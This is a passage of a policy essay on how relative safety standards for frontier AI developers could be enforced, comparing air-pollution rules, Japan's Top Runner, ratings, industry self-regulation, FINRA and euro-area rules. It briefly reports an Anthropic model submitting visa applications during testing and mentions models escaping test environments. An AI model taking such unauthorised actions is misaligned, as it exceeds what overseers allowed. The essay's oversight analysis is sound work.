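On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on frontier AI. Under the accord, each company monitors its models during training and use, has an internal team test whether the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor to assess it, and makes an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems. Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord imposes no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance.

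The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed the first deadlines on 3 December, as CNA reported:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a process for its internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January, the companies will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

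The order of these steps is odd because the auditor arrives a month before the standards it will check. Each company also sets its own standards, so auditors could approve two companies with very different safety practices, and both companies would have met their commitments.

The accord still has some force. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* mentions that the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public, might punish a signatory for breaking its public commitment. This would enforce a company's own promises, as SB 53 does, but would not make a signatory improve weak controls that it had described honestly. The think tank also sees an advantage in letting companies choose auditors without a government licence, which LawAI and Scholl would presumably consider the accord's biggest weakness.

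The task force can also respond to particular failures. Its first formal "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. As with Fable 5, the government reacted to one company's conduct before any common standard existed.

### Who stays outside, and whether expulsion would hurt

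The voluntary schemes mostly attract developers that already score well on safety. The three companies behind the planned standards authority have held the top three places in every edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. If the authority improved their practices and nobody else joined, the gap would widen. The White House accord is broader, with Meta and xAI as members, but it leaves out Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, four of the bottom six companies in the index.

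The state laws have a similar weakness for a different reason. Some laggards probably fall below the laws' threshold of 10²⁶ training calculations, and techniques that let developers do more with less computing power will move more models below it. Thomas and ARI both want regulators to eventually replace this measure with a test of what a model can do. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it covers more of these companies.

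An AI developer expelled from a voluntary standards body would lose some reputation, but it could keep selling the same model to the same customers. The damage to its reputation may not deter them, since xAI won US defence business despite repeated scandals. Expulsion from FINRA is serious because a stockbroker generally can't deal with the public without belonging to it. Expulsion from an AI standards body would be a weak threat unless developers similarly needed membership to do business.

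Governments could provide one without passing a law by buying only from members in good standing. Thomas suggests this for federal contracts, together with a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The agreement would protect members from antitrust claims. The purchasing rule would matter to xAI, Google and OpenAI, which all sell to the government. But the Defense Department has so far pressed developers for fewer restrictions, so it might resist a rule that prevented it from buying the model it wanted.

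The stronger version is the final stage of Hassabis's plan, in which no developer, American or foreign, could deploy in the United States without passing the tests. Thomas would give foreign developers no vote on the rules and would bar cloud companies and resellers from offering uncertified foreign models. Because foreign developers may have no interest in certifying open models, Thomas proposes a register of open-model versions tested at public expense. American businesses could use only registered versions and would have to declare that they hadn't weakened the safeguards.

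Losing the American market would be a disaster for OpenAI or Anthropic, but if a Chinese developer that publishes its weights for free were banned, most of the harm would fall on the American companies that had been using them. A ban would also be least able to stop the users most likely to misuse a model. Thomas accepts that a determined individual could still download a banned model, but expects the rules to reach businesses, which account for most use.

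## How ratings, certification and relative standards have worked in other industries

No AI regulator appears to have penalised a developer for falling behind its rivals on safety. Governments have used relative standards in other industries for decades, most directly in American air-pollution law and Japanese energy policy.

### Matching the best-performing plants

Until 1990, the US Environmental Protection Agency set limits on toxic air pollutants one substance at a time, and had to show how dangerous each one was. It covered only seven substances in two decades, according to *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992). Congress then listed more than a hundred pollutants and told the agency to start from the emission levels the cleanest plants were already achieving.

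Under the U.S. Code, existing plants of a given type must control emissions at least as well as the average of the best-performing 12 percent, or of the best five if there are fewer than 30 such plants. A new plant must match the best similar plant. According to EPA (2015), the agency ranks plants using questionnaires and other emissions data. The minimum applies regardless of cost, as the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. Envtl. Protection Agency* (2001).

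Suppose there are 50 plants of one type, and the best 12 percent, six plants, emit 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9 units of a pollutant. Their average is 5, so every plant would have to emit no more than 5 units, including the two leaders that emit 7 and 9. This rule is stricter than a cap on the gap, which would let laggards stay some distance behind the leaders' average.

The EPA writes the result into a regulation as a number, so the limit stays at 5 even if the leaders later relax their own controls. The agency must review each limit at least every eight years.

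Because even the best plants might pollute too much, Congress also required the EPA to tighten each limit within eight years of setting it if the remaining pollution still threatens public health. For substances that cause cancer, the EPA must act if that pollution raises the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk by more than one in a million. A purely relative rule includes no check on whether the leader is safe.

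The agency then issued 96 standards for 174 types of industrial site. Existing plants generally had up to three years to comply, and some laggards closed instead. Congress applied the same 12 percent rule to waste incinerators. When the EPA set limits for those burning medical waste in 1997, about 2,400 were operating. By 2009 there were fewer than 60. Most hospitals found it cheaper to treat their waste another way than to add pollution controls, so the gap closed largely because the laggards shut down. If a few of the dozen frontier AI developers left the market, competition would fall noticeably.

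There is little direct evidence on whether clean plants held back to keep the limit loose. The law gives them less reason to, because the average excludes any plant that only recently reached the strictest emission rate in use. The cut-off is 18 months before the EPA proposes the limit or 30 months before it issues the limit, whichever is later. A plant that has just installed the best equipment therefore doesn't immediately tighten the limit for everyone. In a large industry, one plant also has little effect on the average.

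The disputes were mostly over how to calculate the limits. At first the EPA identified the control technology used by the median plant among the best performers, then based the limit on emissions from the worst-performing plant with that technology. The D.C. Circuit rejected this method in 2001 because the law refers to what the best plants achieve, and a badly run plant can have the same equipment as a good one. The court described the method again in a later case about brick kilns.

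The agency also adds an allowance for variability, since even a clean plant's emissions sometimes rise. NACAA (2012), which represents state and local air regulators, objected that the allowances for industrial boilers were far too generous. In most of the proposed subcategories, the limit for new boilers, based on the best unit, was looser than the limit for existing ones, based on the best 12 percent. That should happen only if the allowance outweighs the difference in measured emissions. The allowance was probably so large because a single unit supplies few test results, which widens the statistical margin. AI safety scores are much noisier than smokestack readings, so a regulator that added a fair margin for error might excuse most of the developers that lag behind.

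The version for small industries can be applied to AI using the Future of Life Institute's latest index, where the five best scores average 1.83. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind score above that, but Meta and Z.ai, the other two in the top five, would fail. If Anthropic's score dropped by a full point before the regulator set the limit, the limit would be 0.20 lower. A limit tied to the top score would fall by 0.38, because OpenAI would become the leader. In this case, averaging roughly halves one company's influence on the limit.

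### Setting the target from the best product on sale

Since 1998, Japan's Top Runner programme has set energy-efficiency targets for products such as refrigerators, televisions and cars. Officials previously negotiated targets using information from manufacturers. Under Top Runner, they start with the most efficient product on the market in each category and add the progress they expect, according to the government's brochure *Top Runner Program* (2015). For small air conditioners, they set the 2010 target 3 to 4 percent above the best products of 2005, according to the International Energy Agency's page *Japan-Top runner-Room AC,Split AC*.

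The officials define categories by size and function, so a large television doesn't have to match a small one. They leave out products that a company probably sells at a loss to improve its image, and products that depend on unproven technology. This makes it harder for one company to raise the target with a product that nobody could sell at a profit.

Manufacturers then have three to ten years to meet the target. Each has to meet it on average across the units it ships in a category, so it can keep selling an inefficient model if it sells enough efficient ones. If a large manufacturer falls well short, the minister can advise it to improve, then publish that advice, then order it to comply.

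Japan's energy conservation centre (ECCJ, 2006) compared gains in energy efficiency with the original forecasts. Refrigerators improved by 55.2% against a forecast of 30.5%, televisions by 25.7% against 16.4%, and air conditioners by 67.8% against 66.1%. The guide bigEE cites a 2012 United Nations report which found that the Japanese government had never had to publicly name a manufacturer for non-compliance.

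These figures are encouraging about the laggards, but they don't show that the relative target caused the improvement. Efficiency was improving in other countries too, and a product that beats its forecast by 25 points may have had an easy target. *Household Appliances in Japan and the Philippines*, a review for the Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC, judged the energy savings significant but could not tell whether Japan had achieved them cost-effectively. *A MEPS is a MEPS is a MEPS*, which compares Japan's system with the European Union's ordinary minimum standards, found that both contribute significantly to their governments' energy targets. So it isn't clear that basing the target on the leader's performance works better than a well-chosen minimum standard.

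The programme also provides rare evidence on whether leading firms hold back. *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change* (Amano, 2016) studied 854 television models sold in Japan between 2008 and 2012. The government fixed the 2012 target in about February 2009. The efficiency of the best new televisions jumped just afterwards, as if manufacturers had been waiting until their best products could no longer raise the target.

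The jump appeared only among full high-definition sets. Amano attributes this to manufacturers buying full high-definition panels from the same few suppliers, which gave them similar costs. None of them could gain much by pushing the target up, and all of them benefited from a loose one. For other televisions, he estimates that adding efficiency cost the least efficient manufacturer 12.7 times as much as the most efficient one, compared with 5.4 times for full high-definition sets. Among these other televisions, a manufacturer with a cost advantage had a reason to release a very efficient model even if few people bought it, because the resulting target would hurt its rivals more.

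Amano called the cost estimates preliminary, and the two kinds of television may differ in other ways. But his model also predicts more holding back in concentrated markets. Both findings are a problem for a cap on the safety gap between AI developers, because there are few developers and the top three probably face fairly similar costs for safety work. If one of them had a large advantage in safety, it might push the standard up instead, as critics of regulatory capture fear.

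Leading companies can also agree to hold back. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to slow the development of pollution controls, and they settled. When Congress set strict emission limits the following year, the companies insisted that they could not meet them. Amano recounts that two months after the EPA agreed to extend the deadlines, one of the companies announced technology that would meet the limits. A regulator that relies on leading companies to show what is feasible has to consider that they may have agreed not to show it. Collusion is also the main weakness in the theory of yardstick competition.

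### Ratings that buyers act on

Unlike these two programmes, public ratings need the public to care. A well-known example is restaurant grading in Los Angeles County. In late 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens, and from January 1998 the county had restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, the 80s a B and the 70s a C. The county had already been inspecting restaurants, but customers had rarely seen the results.

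Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that after restaurants began disclosing hygiene grades, inspection scores rose and customers began to respond to hygiene. Revenue rose by 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by 1 percent at those with a C. They also found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent, which made the study a standard argument for disclosure.

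The finding that the grades reduced illness has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, repeated the analysis with better data and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, so illness would have fallen anyway. Neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same improvement. The grades did change restaurants' scores and where people ate, but it is uncertain whether they made anyone healthier.

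Restaurant hygiene scores can rise without much change in the kitchen. When New York introduced similar grades in 2010, scores bunched just inside the cutoff for an A. Inspectors may have been giving borderline restaurants the benefit of the doubt, much as auditors in Gujarat reported most factories as just under the pollution limit.

Crash-test ratings have a firmer record. In the late 1970s, the US government began publishing results from frontal crash tests at 35 miles per hour, 5 miles per hour faster than the test every car had to pass by law. The law set a minimum level of safety, and manufacturers competed above it on the published results.

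Euro NCAP, a European consortium that crash-tests cars, published its first results in 1997. The small Rover 100 got one star for protecting adults, and Rover stopped making it within about a year. Manufacturers complained that the test was so severe that no car could earn four stars, but a Volvo did so a few months later. A regulator can use a result like this to answer companies that call a standard impossible, but only if somebody has run the test.

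Crash ratings also predict how well cars protect drivers in real crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, found that drivers of cars with its best rating in one frontal test were 46 percent less likely to die in a real frontal crash than drivers of cars with the worst.

Manufacturers still designed cars for the specific test. In 2012 the IIHS introduced a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. It first tested eleven luxury and near-luxury cars, and only three did acceptably or better. Manufacturers soon strengthened their designs. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had the top rating on the driver's side, and only one did equally well. The IIHS then began rating the passenger's side too, and the results improved. A rating body can keep up with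 gaming if it controls its own tests and is willing to change them.

Diners and drivers responded partly because the ratings were simple and appeared where they made their choice. Since 2007, new cars in the United States have had to show their star ratings on the window sticker. Televisions in Japan also carried star ratings, and Amano estimated that buyers would pay over $500 more for five stars than for four, although the improvement saved them only about $250 in electricity. A clear label can evidently lead buyers to pay more for an improvement than it is directly worth to them.

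The more important reason is that the benefit went to the person choosing the car. Euro NCAP also scored how badly a car would injure a pedestrian, and for years manufacturers that had earned five stars for protecting occupants did poorly on this score. They improved after the EU made some pedestrian protection compulsory and after Euro NCAP, in 2009, merged the pedestrian result into a single overall rating, so that a car could no longer get five stars without doing well on it. AI buyers likewise benefit from choosing a more reliable chatbot, but a biological weapon made with an AI's help would endanger people who had no part in choosing the product, as pedestrians have no part in choosing the car that hits them.

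### Peer regulation with and without consequences

An industry sometimes polices itself after a disaster that damages all of its companies. In 1984 a gas leak from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 by requiring its members to adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accidents and dealing with the public.

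King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. They followed more than 3,000 plants from 1987 to 1996, comparing their releases of toxic chemicals with those of similar plants. Members improved no faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. In those years nobody outside the companies checked whether they followed the program's codes, and the industry association did not expel members that fell short. Companies with poor records could therefore join and benefit from the program's reputation without improving. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

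Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that the programme did cut accidents at members' plants by about two thirds. An accident destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, whereas legal emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If that explains the difference, voluntary codes work best for harms that companies already have a reason to avoid.

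The nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. Teams that include engineers from other utilities spend weeks at a plant, inspect how it runs and give it a rating from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public, but the utilities' chief executives learn one another's at a yearly meeting. The industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The utilities own that insurer, so they share the cost of one another's accidents.

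Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around one in the early 1990s. It's impossible to say how much of this decline INPO caused, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, was also tightening its rules.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows more clearly how INPO and the NRC worked together. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that their recovery plan was inadequate, and within weeks the top executives were leaving. INPO's criticism had more effect once the company had to convince a regulator before it could restart its reactors.

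INPO probably did better than Responsible Care mainly because its inspections had consequences, although the utilities also had an unusually strong fear of sharing the blame for another accident. Both industries had official regulators, but INPO's inspections found faults that the nuclear regulator cared about too, and a bad rating cost a utility money even if the regulator did nothing. American law let chemical companies release much of the pollution that King and Lenox counted, and no agency acted on breaches of Responsible Care's codes.

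INPO has limits too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the top of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed it. Insurance was also never enough by itself. Thomas (2026) writes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that private insurers offer policies of only $500 million for a nuclear plant, less than the cover for a single airliner.

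### Certifiers that competed for the companies they judged

Scholl cites the failure of the credit-rating agencies that banks paid before the 2008 crisis as a warning about private AI verifiers. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's alone gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities that had received that rating in 2006.

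Payment by the rated company can't fully explain why credit rating agencies failed on mortgage securities, because the same agencies rated corporate bonds on the same terms and did much better. Companies usually have their bonds rated by both of the largest agencies. In mortgage securities, a few large banks brought repeat business, could take a deal elsewhere, and could adjust it until the agency's formula gave the rating they wanted. Investors had also stopped checking the underlying loans.

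*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines corporate bond ratings during a period when a third agency, Fitch, gained market share from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. As Fitch grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. This bears directly on plans for a market of AI verifiers, because more competition for clients worsened even fairly good ratings. Standard & Poor's settled claims over its mortgage ratings for $1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's did so for $864 million in 2017, about a decade after the ratings were issued.

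Certification of medical devices in Europe failed in a similar way. A manufacturer could choose any of about 80 private certifiers, called notified bodies, and approval from one let it sell throughout the EU. In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with serious design faults and found certifiers prepared to approve it.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years, and surgeons put them into hundreds of thousands of women. Its certifier, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory eight times, always with notice, and checked the quality paperwork rather than the implants. The French regulator uncovered the fraud in 2010 when it inspected the factory. The EU's highest court later ruled that the certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the product.

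The two failures had different causes, and fixing one would not fix the other. The mortgage raters had the information but also had a reason to be lenient, while the implant certifier was deceived because it looked only at what the manufacturer chose to show it. Even if the government assigned AI auditors at random, an auditor that relied on the developer's records could still miss a skipped test.

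The EU now requires medical device certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples. It has also made them reapply for their own approval. Many didn't qualify or didn't apply, which left too few to handle the work, so in 2023 the EU had to postpone its deadlines for older devices to as late as 2028. Strict rules for AI verifiers could cause similar delays, and a developer is unlikely to wait years to release a model.

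### FINRA's mixed record

Many AI proposals copy FINRA, the stockbrokers' body, which is well funded, can change its rules quickly and can impose serious penalties. Thomas puts its budget at $1.3 billion, almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises it. Minor rule changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and a full revision often takes a few months. FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or bar it from the business. Thomas notes that its board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry.

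FINRA and its predecessor, NASD, have a less impressive record on misconduct that benefited their members. In the early 1990s, share prices moved in eighths of a dollar. Two academics, Christie and Schultz, used public data in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994) and found that dealers almost never used the odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, which kept the difference between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. The SEC censured NASD in 1996 for failing to police its members, and later required more public representatives on its board, according to Thomas.

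A cap on the gap would not have caught this behaviour either, because the dealers were all doing the same thing and none was far behind the best. Someone had to ask what prices would have been if the dealers had been competing.

FINRA, which oversaw Bernard Madoff's brokerage, and the SEC both failed to detect his fraud before it collapsed in 2008. Madoff had been prominent in the industry's own institutions. Thomas reasonably argues that a fraudster can hide much more easily among more than 3,000 firms than among a dozen AI developers. But an industry body with a dozen members would find it harder to punish any one of them, since each would pay a large share of its costs or have a large say in its rules.

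FINRA's compulsory membership and common rulebook have removed many of the worst offenders, but they have also left a wide gap in misconduct between member firms. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's records to study American financial advisers. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, but the share was above 15 percent at some of the largest firms. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, and 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year, often at firms that employed more offenders.

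### Which of these conditions AI developers meet

| Case | What it measures | Who checks | Penalty | Effect on laggards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-performing 12 percent | Emissions | EPA, using plants' data and tests | Fines and court orders | Had to reach the leaders' average; many incinerators closed |
| Top Runner | Energy use of products sold | Japan's energy agency, from manufacturers' returns | Advice, publicity, then orders | Average efficiency beat most forecasts; weak models could stay on sale |
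| Los Angeles hygiene grades | Inspection score | County inspectors | Lost customers | Scores rose; health benefit in doubt |
| Crash ratings | Damage in set crashes | Government, consumer and insurer-funded laboratories | Lost sales | Improved quickly on what was tested |
| Responsible Care (1990s) | Adoption of codes | The companies themselves | None in practice | No faster cut in pollution, though fewer accidents |
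| INPO | Peer rating of a plant | Industry inspectors | Costlier insurance and pressure from peers, with a regulator able to close plants | Improved, but the regulator's share is unclear |
| Mortgage ratings before 2008 | Risk of default | Agencies that the banks chose and paid | Settlements about ten years later | Weak securities looked safe |
| EU device certification before reform | Mostly design documents and quality systems | Private certifiers that manufacturers chose | Rarely any for certifiers | Dangerous products stayed on sale |
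| FINRA | Conduct of brokers | FINRA staff under the SEC | Fines, suspension, bars | Removed some; a wide gap remained |

In the more successful cases, someone other than the company could measure what mattered. This is only partly true of AI, because outsiders can attack a released model but can't easily measure security or internal testing. Disasters are also rare. The IIHS could compare its car ratings with thousands of real crashes each year, but nobody can check whether a developer with a high score is less likely to cause a catastrophe that has never happened. The nuclear industry dealt with this problem by counting smaller events, such as emergency shutdowns. AI developers could do the same with security breaches and models that escape their test environments, provided they were required to report them.

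The reference point also has to be hard for one company to move. There are only about a dozen frontier AI developers, so one of them could move it fairly easily. The American approach of turning the leaders' performance into a fixed number helps, because the number doesn't fall if the leaders later relax. But leaders can still hold back before the regulator measures them, as the Japanese television makers seem to have done, so the regulator would need other evidence of what is feasible.

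The EPA reviews its limits every eight years, and Top Runner gives companies at least three years to meet its targets. AI developers release new flagship models several times a year, so a fixed limit on either schedule could be out of date before it took effect. FINRA's quick procedure for small rule changes and the IIHS's practice of adding new crash tests suit AI better, but both rely on an expert body with its own funding.

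Public ratings could help with reliability, privacy and how chatbots interact with children. When the dangers fall mostly on people who don't use the product, a regulator that can stop the product has to impose the penalty, and some governments now have that power. However, one of a dozen AI companies is harder to punish than one of 3,000 brokers, especially when a government buys from several of those companies.

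Independent checking is the easiest condition to meet, because it depends on who chooses and pays the auditor rather than on the technology. So far, developers mostly choose their own auditors.

INPO's members feared that an accident at any plant could close every plant, and AI developers may come to feel the same way about a catastrophe. But most utilities at the time sold electricity in their own territories, so a good operator could send its engineers to help a bad one without losing customers. An AI developer that did this would be helping a competitor.

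## How enforcement against firms differs from enforcement against states

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 capped the inflation gap between countries that wanted to adopt the euro and the three EU countries with the most stable prices. An applicant's inflation could be at most 1.5 percentage points above theirs. The treaty also set fixed limits, including a budget deficit of 3 percent of GDP.

### A cap that countries had to meet to join

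In the 1998 test the best performers were Austria, France and Ireland. Their inflation averaged about 1.2 percent, so the limit was 2.7 percent. Greece had 5.2 percent and failed. Eleven countries passed and adopted the euro the following year.

Governments tried hard to qualify for the euro because a country that exceeded the inflation limit could not join. Italy cut its inflation from above 5 percent in 1995 to 1.8 percent in the test year. The limit does not explain all of that fall, since inflation was falling across the rich world, including in countries that had no plans to join.

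The euro's inflation test for new members had trouble with close cases, as a test based on noisy AI safety scores would. Lithuania failed in 2006 because its inflation was 2.7 percent and the limit was 2.6. Two of the three countries whose inflation rates set that limit, Sweden and Poland, didn't use the euro. In 2010 officials left Ireland out of the calculation because its prices were falling in a deep recession, and including it would have made the limit far too strict. A regulator of AI developers would need similar discretion to exclude a leader whose score had an unusual cause, and the other developers would dispute every use of it.

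The bigger weakness was that the inflation cap stopped applying once a country had joined the euro. By 2002 Irish inflation was more than three points above Germany's, although Ireland had been one of the low-inflation countries used to calculate the cap four years earlier. The treaty did not allow a member to be expelled. An AI rule that applied only at entry, such as a licence to sell, would fail in the same way unless the regulator could withdraw the licence.

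### The deficit rules that France and Germany escaped

The deficit limit still applied after a country joined the euro. Under the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, which Germany had pushed for, a country that kept breaking the limit could eventually have to pay up to 0.5 percent of its GDP a year. For Germany, this would have been about €11 billion.

France and Germany both ran deficits above 3 percent of GDP in 2002 and 2003. In November 2003 the European Commission asked the member states' finance ministers to take the next step towards sanctions, but the ministers put the cases on hold. The EU's highest court annulled part of that decision in 2004 but confirmed that ministers didn't have to follow the Commission's recommendations. Governments then loosened the rules. Portugal, a much smaller country, had raised its sales tax in 2002 to reduce its deficit.

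The ministers who judged France and Germany over their deficits knew that their own country might be next. So in 2011 the EU changed the voting rule so that a proposed fine would take effect unless a large majority of ministers rejected it. In 2016 Spain and Portugal were in breach, and the Commission itself recommended a fine of zero. When reporters asked its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, why France had been getting extra leeway, he answered "because it is France". No country has ever paid a fine for an excessive deficit.

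Bond investors were supposed to help by charging careless governments higher interest. A committee chaired by Jacques Delors, which drew up the plan for the euro in 1989, had warned that this pressure might be either too slow and weak or too sudden and disruptive, and it turned out to be both. In 2007 Greece paid only about 0.3 percentage points more than Germany to borrow for ten years. In October 2009 a new Greek government announced that the deficit would be double the previous forecast. By the following spring Greece needed a rescue, and by early 2012 the difference in borrowing costs was more than 20 percentage points.

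Investors had relied on official figures that were wrong, and many of them probably expected other governments to step in. AI investors are in a similar position because they see little of what happens inside a developer and might expect a government to rescue a company it depends on.

### Sanctions that work through access

Regimes that control access to something valuable have done better than the deficit rules. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a body of about 40 members, sets standards against money laundering and reviews how well countries meet them. If a country has serious gaps and promises to fix them, the FATF puts it on a public "grey list". The FATF cannot fine anyone, but foreign banks harm listed countries by checking payments from them more closely or refusing to handle them.

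Kida and Paetzold, in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. Collin, Cook and Soramäki, who studied international payment records in 2016, found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad but sent no fewer. Both estimates are somewhat uncertain because listed countries often have other troubles that would deter investors. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than others did. A law can go unused, and the FATF now also assesses whether a country's system achieves 11 practical outcomes.

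The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards and audits each country's regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives these standards force because it can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if the country's oversight falls short (Trager, Harack and colleagues, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, 2023). In practice, the FAA usually lets those airlines keep their existing flights but not add new ones.

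The FAA downgraded India in January 2014 and restored its rating in April 2015, after India agreed to hire dozens more inspectors. Mexico took more than two years to recover its rating, during which American airlines could still add flights between the two countries. There seems to be no good study of whether the ratings reduce accidents, so the evidence is mainly that governments respond to them. The pressure is indirect, in that a well-run airline with a weak regulator suffers and lobbies its government to improve.

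Ships are subject to the law of the country whose flag they fly, and some of these countries are lax. European ports have coordinated inspections of foreign ships since 1982. They rank flags by how often inspectors detain their ships, inspect ships from the worst flags more often and ban repeat offenders. In 2008 Cariou, Mejia and Wolff reported that ships inspected in Sweden had 63 percent fewer faults at their next inspection. Part of this may be chance, since a ship that does unusually badly once will tend to do better the next time. In 2011 Cariou and Wolff found that ships with more faults were also more likely to change flag, so a port that relied on the flag alone would miss some of the worst ships.

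These regimes can penalize a country without its agreement because the banks, the FAA and the ports each control something that the country or its companies want. Trager and colleagues cite research that compared international treaties and found that those with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. But all three regimes use fixed standards, so they show how to enforce a floor rather than a cap.

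### Firms and states as targets

Proposals for AI treaties often draw on these cases, while proposals for regulation draw on past enforcement against companies. States and companies differ as targets of enforcement in several ways, and foreign companies differ from domestic ones.

| | Firm at home | Firm abroad | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal superior | Its government and courts | Only where it sells or has assets | None without its consent |
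| Fines and closure | Both possible | Exclusion from the market | Fines need other states' support, and nobody can close it |
| Exit | Can relocate | Can stop selling there | Can leave the agreement |
| Secrecy | Inspectors can demand entry and records | Home government may refuse to help | Outsiders rely on its own reports |
| Replaceability | Rivals can serve its customers | Same, if rivals sell there | None |
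| Reciprocity | Not needed | Home government may retaliate | Partners can suspend their own obligations |
| Legitimacy | Its own country's laws | Rules that foreigners wrote | Rules that it agreed to, but penalties fall on its taxpayers |

Domestic firms seem to be by far the easiest targets for enforcement, and some recent events support this. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic complied by suspending both models entirely for several weeks (Fortune, 2026). By contrast, the EU has not collected a single deficit fine from a member state in more than 20 years.

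American prosecutors can also charge companies, whereas no prosecutor could charge France over its budget. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes guidance from December on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of businesses that build or use AI, with attention to independent testing and to limits on what a system may do by itself.

Reciprocity is the difference that matters most for a cap on the safety gap. When one state breaks a treaty, the others usually respond by suspending their own obligations, so the main penalty for a breach is more of the same behaviour. Developers with competitor-contingent clauses respond to one another in much the same way. A government can instead punish Cedar, the careless developer in the invented example, without letting Alder lower its own standards, so it can close the gap by raising Cedar's.

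A government may be able to punish a company but unwilling to do so because it relies on the company's work. Around the time of the Commerce Department's order, Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to carry out offensive cyber operations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The government can order such a company to stop, but it would also lose the company's help.

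*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that the idea of a race between nations turns this dependence into an argument against rules in general. OpenAI has warned the US government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China, but Congress did not enact it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also warns of a race to the bottom on regulation between the United States and China. If each government relaxes its rules because the other might, both countries end up with weaker rules, and their companies benefit.

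Abiri replies that the lead isn't worth the sacrifice because it doesn't last. He points out that the gap in performance between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. This is a good argument against giving up permanent safeguards, but it will not convince a government that thinks a few months could be decisive.

Banks have had this kind of protection. In 2012 HSBC admitted to serious failures to prevent money laundering and paid $1.9 billion, but the US Justice Department did not prosecute it. A congressional inquiry later found that fear for the financial system had influenced the decision. The Commission treated France in a similar way, although HSBC paid a penalty and France did not. Size and usefulness seem to protect firms as well as states.

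Strict enforcement should be easier against an AI company because customers can switch to another chatbot within minutes. It would be harder against a company whose models were part of a military's systems. Closing a developer also doesn't end its work, since its staff would join competitors and someone would buy its models.

Developers can threaten to leave as well. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The threat wasn't very credible because the EU is a large market. Such a threat would be more credible against a small country, which is one reason for small countries to act together.

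A firm is therefore easier to enforce against than a state if its own government wants to act and could do without the firm for a while. This is least likely to hold for the leading developers in each country, and it doesn't help a regulator that cannot reach a company abroad.

### Why developers cannot simply agree on a cap

In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan signed a treaty that fixed the ratio of their battleship tonnage at 5:5:3. The treaty lawfully capped both output and the gap between rivals, whereas three companies that fixed the ratio of their output would be running a cartel.

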